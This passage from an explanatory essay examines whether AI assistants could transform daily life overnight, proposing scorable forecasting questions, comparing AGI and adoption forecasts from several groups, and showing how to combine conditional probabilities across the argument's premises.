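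The same could happen in closer relationships. Jedlička describes an experiment in which children bonded within days with robots that couldn't speak, and turned to them for comfort while their mothers were away. He accepts that there is no conclusive evidence yet that AI replaces people in the long run. He expects some people to grow attached to AI and others to resist it because they feel it limits their freedom. Altman thinks people have a lasting advantage over AI because humans are hard-wired to care about other people and don't care much about machines.

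An assistant could strengthen some marriages and end others. Some couples quarrel mostly about money and chores, and they might get on better if an assistant took over the bills and the planning. Others stay together partly because neither could manage alone, and with an assistant's help some of them would leave. The change might not show up in the divorce rate, which could stay the same while different couples divorced.

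If needing each other less did change society, it would do so even though the assistant had solved each person's problem. Ruth wouldn't notice any loss if she got her deposit back without asking anyone for help. But if people across a whole city solved their problems this way for ten years, they might know fewer of their neighbours, and time-use surveys would probably show them spending more hours alone.

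## Forecasting questions and current forecasts

Two people could agree about each of Ruth's problems and still disagree about whether the assistant would transform her city overnight. To find out who is right, they have to turn the disagreement into questions that someone can score later. A good question specifies the measure, the threshold, the deadline, and the data source used to settle the answer.

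Many published forecasts lack at least one of these. The Tribune's *AI adoption set to accelerate* (2026) reports that 97% of chief economists in a World Economic Forum survey expected AI adoption to increase over the next year. That forecast would be correct even if adoption rose by only a tenth of a percentage point.

Vague terms cause similar trouble. Sarma and colleagues quote Anthropic's 2025 prediction that "powerful AI" would emerge in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* had to restate this prediction as a falsifiable claim before explaining why it was unlikely to come true.

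People can disagree about whether even a clear threshold has been met if they haven't agreed who decides. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress" at roughly twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. In early November 2026 the company said it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026) read METR's report on Anthropic and concluded, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, that the company had probably crossed it already.

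### One question for each premise

The questions below use an imaginary test of 200 everyday errands. An independent organisation keeps the errands secret and never changes them. An agent passes if it fully completes 80% of them.

| Premise | Question | Deadline | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The ability arrives suddenly | Will the best score on the errands test go from below 40% to 80% within six months? | End of 2030 | The organisation that runs the test |
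| 2. Nearly everyone uses it at once | How many months after the first agent passes will 25% of US adults use such agents every week? Six or fewer counts as "at once". | Six months after the first pass; void if none passes by the end of 2030 | A monthly survey that never changes its wording |
| 3. It can fix people's problems quickly | After 30 days, will the share of people whose main problem has gone be at least 30 percentage points higher with an agent than with search and chatbots? | End of 2031 | A randomised trial with at least 2,000 adults |
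| 4. Individual fixes add up to social change | Within two years of 25% weekly use, will at least three of five measures of daily life change twice as much as in any two years from 2003 to 2019? | Two years after 25% weekly use; void if use stays below 25% until 2035 | Official statistics that the forecasters name in advance |

The five measures for premise 4 could be hours worked, hours spent alone, marriages, house moves and court claims. Requiring three of the five makes one odd result less likely to decide the answer.

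These thresholds are easier to meet than the overnight argument implies. They allow six months instead of one night, and require only a quarter of adults instead of nearly everyone. A no on the question about use would therefore be strong evidence against the argument, but a yes would leave much of it unproven.

The survey for premise 2 has to run every month. Pew's figures for ChatGPT came from 2024 and 2026, and surveys two years apart can't show whether weekly use reached 25% after three months or after twenty. The forecasters also have to agree when to start counting. If they start when an agent passes the test, and its maker then withholds it for a year, uptake will look slow however eager people are to use it. They should still start then, because the overnight argument depends on the whole process being fast.

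Some existing questions are closely related. *What will the percent of US workers that use AI daily be*, on the public forecasting site Metaculus, covers use at work, though daily use of today's AI may be weak evidence about an assistant that always works. *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030?* reproduces a better-specified question, which will be resolved using a study by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. If that study has no suitable update, a panel of experts will pick a similar one.

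The questions about use and daily life are conditional, meaning they apply only if something else happens first. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI forecasters now match or beat top human forecasters on ordinary questions, but a test about a year earlier found them significantly worse at conditional ones.

A conditional forecast also doesn't show what caused the result. Suppose weekly use rises faster if an agent passes the test in 2027 than if one passes in 2030. This may be because companies that spend heavily on AI make an early pass more likely and also spend heavily on advertising, which increases use.

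### Why a date for AGI is not a date for daily life

Forecasters have mostly predicted when AGI will arrive. Their forecasts don't cover how quickly AI would transform the economy and society if it reached the level of AGI. Sarma and colleagues call this question the "diffusion crux". A crux is a question on which different answers lead people to different forecasts.

Suppose someone is sure that AGI will arrive in 2030 but thinks daily life could take from 2 to 30 years to change after that. They would then expect daily life to change between 2032 and 2060. Learning that AGI will arrive a year earlier would hardly improve that forecast.

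Some forecasters give separate probabilities for AI being able to do jobs and for AI actually doing them, so someone can accept one and reject the other. One forecast in an Astral Codex Ten comment thread gives a 25% chance of AGI by 2027, defined as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. A separate forecast, as a commenter restates it, gives a 50% chance that AI will actually be doing half of those jobs less than ten years after AGI emerges.

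The evidence on diffusion so far supports both sides. In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools, although they believed the tools had made them 20% faster. People's own reports that AI helps them are therefore a poor measure of whether it does. A study of the Danish labour market found almost no effect from AI through early 2024. That result fits slow diffusion, but it also fits the start of a "productivity J-curve", in which the gains come only after firms have reorganised, as they did with electric motors.

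Sarma and colleagues therefore doubt that evidence will gradually settle the question. People who expect fast diffusion can reply that tools from 2024 and 2025 are weak evidence about an AI that could solve its own deployment problems. That may be true, but it means almost no evidence available before AGI would change their minds.

### What forecasters expected in 2026

The detailed forecast with the shortest timeline comes from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows progress much. They mean roughly that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

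Their simple extrapolations put the arrival of the superhuman researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. But the methods are not independent, since several rely on Anthropic's figures or METR's report. They published quickly and warn that the modelling may contain errors, but doubt that any would change the main conclusions.

Zvi looked at the same evidence and put the chance of such a researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. Cotra calculates that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds, but a one-time gain in speed would not compound.

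Larger groups give later dates. The Metaculus community's median forecast for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. By late July 2026, the site showed October 2032 for the "first general AI system" and August 2028 for "weakly general AI".

AI Impacts surveyed 1,580 AI researchers in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. Only about 10% of those invited replied, and researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented.

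The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel that also covers adoption. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes its 339 members from industry, academia and policy. Narayanan, who expects slow diffusion, co-wrote the paper. In June 2026, the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gave the panel's median date for AGI as 2050, assuming that it arrives before 2100. Superforecasters, who have excellent records on shorter-term questions, said 2047.

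The most relevant sceptical forecast here is that society will change slowly even if AGI arrives soon. Sarma and colleagues describe "economic skeptics", who may expect AGI soon but do not expect it to transform the economy until the 2040s or later. In January 2026, Malcolm Murray, who worked on the *International AI Safety Report*, also doubted that change would be fast. HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026) quotes him as saying that "enormous inertia" in the real world will delay full social change.

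| Forecaster | When made | What would happen | Forecast | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI researchers replace the best human ones | Likely in 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | "First general AI system" | October 2032 | None |
| AI Impacts survey | December 2024 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 50% by 2042 | None reported |
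| AI Impacts survey | December 2024 | Machines could do every occupation | 50% by 2098 | None reported |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts | June 2026 | Most panel members agree that AGI exists | 50% by 2050 | It happens before 2100 |
| Economic sceptics | Early 2026 | AI transforms the economy | 2040s or later | AGI may come much earlier |

A forecast that assumes AGI will arrive by 2100 can give a median date several years earlier than one that doesn't. The panel's median expert gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100 and, if it does arrive by then, a 50% chance by 2050. If one person held both views, their overall chance of AGI by 2050 would be 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, and their median date would fall between 2050 and 2065.

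### What the panel expects for daily life

Wladawsky-Berger (2025) lists several of the panel's forecasts for daily life. The panel expects generative AI to assist with 18% of American work hours by 2030, up from about 4% in November 2024. It expects 15% of adults to use AI for companionship by 2030 and 30% by 2040, up from 6% in 2025. If that is right, fewer than a third of adults will take a problem like Ruth's loneliness to an AI every day in 2040.

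The panel also forecast how much chatbot users would have to be paid to give up generative AI, a measure of how much they value its help. The median forecast in Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* was $450 a month for 2026, rising to $1,500 a month in 2030 if AI progresses rapidly. The 2030 figure comes to $18,000 a year, almost the same as the $17,530 that people in a 2019 experiment wanted for giving up search engines. A few very heavy users account for much of the average.

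The average expert on the panel thought that 23% of panel members would say in 2030 that the world most resembled a "rapid progress" scenario, in which AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and does years of research in days or weeks. A critic in the discussion of *Introducing LEAP* objects that the 23% may not be a probability. An expert who is sure that 23% of the panel will choose the scenario gives the same answer as one who sees a 23% chance that everybody will. Panel members also choose the scenario that fits best, so they could choose this one even if the events it describes have not happened.

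### How much of the spread comes from definitions

The dates in the table run from 2027 to 2098. The 56-year gap within the AI Impacts survey, between the date for all tasks and the date for all occupations, is the clearest sign that wording causes much of this spread. If machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, they could presumably do every occupation too, so the two dates should be close together. Sarma and colleagues treat the occupations date from an earlier round of the survey as a forecast that includes economic deployment. But as Portfolio describes the question, it is about when machines could do every occupation, whether or not employers used them. The researchers who ran the survey aren't sure why the gap is so large.

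Metaculus forecasts show the same effect on a smaller scale, with more than four years between the dates for "weakly general AI" and the "first general AI system". Henry Papadatos, who directs the nonprofit SaferAI, told the Guardian that the term AGI made sense when AI could only play games such as chess and Go, but means less now that systems are fairly general.

Some forecasts differ widely even though their definitions are fairly similar. The AI Futures Project's white-collar AI would be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's AGI would have to beat most professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The AI Futures Project gives its AI at least a 35% chance of arriving before 2028, while the median expert's answers to the Forecasting Research Institute imply only about a 20%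 chance of AGI by 2039. (This combines an 80% chance of AGI before 2100 with a 25% chance that, if it arrives by then, it arrives by 2039.) The panel answered before METR's report came out, but the AI Futures Project was already expecting much faster progress, so most of the gap is probably a real disagreement about AI.

### How earlier forecasts did

*AI 2027* came out in April 2025. It forecast that agents would improve gradually through 2026, AI would pass human level in the middle of 2027, and superintelligence would follow by early 2028, according to *Introducing AI 2027*, a co-author's post on Astral Codex Ten.

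The forecasters have changed their view of the scenario's pace twice. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the original model had. In January 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the scenario, said that progress seemed somewhat slower than it had described. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved his median date for automated coding from late 2029 to the middle of 2028. By November, Lifland and colleagues judged AI's contribution to research speed to be five months ahead of the scenario.

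Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their own model had assigned a probability of less than 4% to AI speeding up progress as much as METR's report implies. The five-month lead on that one measure also doesn't test the rest of the scenario, including its prediction that the US government would build closer ties with AI companies in early 2027.

Other forecasters were surprised too. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (Wiblin, 2026), the podcaster Rob Wiblin recalls explaining earlier in the year why people had come to expect AGI later. The outlook changed just as he finished the research, and he calls the result perhaps the worst-timed thing he has ever published.

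The expert panel has mostly underestimated how fast AI capabilities would advance. In 2025, only 23% of its experts expected AI to master FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2030. Epoch AI declared the hardest tier saturated in September 2026. In June 2026, the median expert gave a 50% chance that by 2030 an AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a person eight hours. Claude Mythos Preview was already completing four-hour tasks at that rate. The length of the tasks AI can complete has been doubling about every four months, so it may well have reached eight hours before the end of 2026.

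### Have forecasts of adoption been as far off?

Forecasts of adoption have been both too fast and too slow, and fewer of them can be scored yet. In 2021 Kokotajlo published a forecast of the next five years that was remarkably accurate. It was too slow on one capability, expecting AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, when this happened in 2022. But the rise in AI propaganda that he predicted did not happen. Governments can also move faster than forecasters expect, and the United States restricted chip exports to China well over a year before he thought it would.

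Famous predictions about AI and work have mostly been too early. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five forecasts by September 2026, and only the one about an Olympiad gold medal came true. Three of the four wrong forecasts were about work: that radiologists would be obsolete, that AI would write 90% of code, and that agents would join the workforce in 2025. The site picks the "loudest" predictions, though, and people who predict dramatic change within a year or two tend to be louder than people who expect little.

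More cautious forecasters have sometimes guessed too low. The panel expected private investment in AI worldwide to reach $260 billion by 2030, but in the United States alone it reached $286 billion in 2025, according to *AI and the Two Margins of Work*. Investment doesn't measure use, but American firms also slightly underestimated how many of them would be using AI six months later.

The panel's forecast of work hours will be a better test. It expected 8% in 2027 and 18% in 2030. On the logistic curve, rising from 4% to 18% by 2030 requires a growth rate of about 0.3 a year, while ChatGPT use among American adults has grown at about 0.5. The median forecast for 2030 in a small play-money market is between 20% and 25%. The panel may therefore have underestimated the speed of adoption as well, but even 25% of work hours by 2030 would be far from a sudden change.

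### Multiplying the premises

Anyone with a probability for each of the four premises can multiply them. Suppose someone gives a 50% chance that the ability arrives suddenly, 40% that nearly everyone uses it at once, 40% that it can fix people's problems quickly, and 50% that the fixes add up to social change:

0.5 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.04

That makes overnight change 4% likely. The numbers are invented, but even if they were right, the answer could be badly wrong.

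The multiplication works only if each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true. The 40% for immediate use, for example, has to be the chance of immediate use given that the ability arrived suddenly. People who consider each premise separately usually leave that out, and it matters because the premises may share causes. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI becomes extremely powerful and a 50% chance that it disappoints:

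| | If AI is extremely powerful | If AI disappoints | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden ability | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| Immediate use | 70% | 10% | 40% |
| Problems it can fix quickly | 70% | 10% | 40% |
| Fixes that add up | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| All four | 40% | 0.01% | 20% |

The overall chance of each premise is the same as before, but the chance of all four is five times as high.

METR's report is an example of evidence that bears on more than one step. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that it should lead people to expect AI to automate AI research sooner, and to think it more likely that progress would then accelerate all the way to superintelligence. Someone who updated only the first estimate before multiplying the two would get too low a total.

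One premise can also make another less likely. A sudden leap might frighten a company into withholding the assistant, or frighten users away from it. If that cut the chance of immediate use from 40% to 20%, the original answer would fall from 4% to 2%. In the comment thread about knowledge work, the commenter multiplied the chances of early AGI and fast diffusion and got 1 in 16 for AI replacing half of those jobs by 2030. That estimate would be too low if AGI that came so early spread faster than later AGI would, and too high if it caught employers unprepared and spread more slowly.

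Long chains also tend to produce low probabilities. Someone who splits the argument into ten steps and gives each 80% ends up at 11%. If they hesitate to say 98% about steps that are nearly certain, the answer will be too low just because there are so many steps.

Society could also change overnight in some other way. Landlords and students might react to the assistant before it existed, or AI might transform technology without solving anyone's personal problems first. If those other routes had a 10% chance between them, independent of the four premises, the chance of overnight change by any route would be:

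1 − (0.96 × 0.90) = 0.136

That is about 14%, and most of it has nothing to do with whether an assistant could get Ruth's deposit back.
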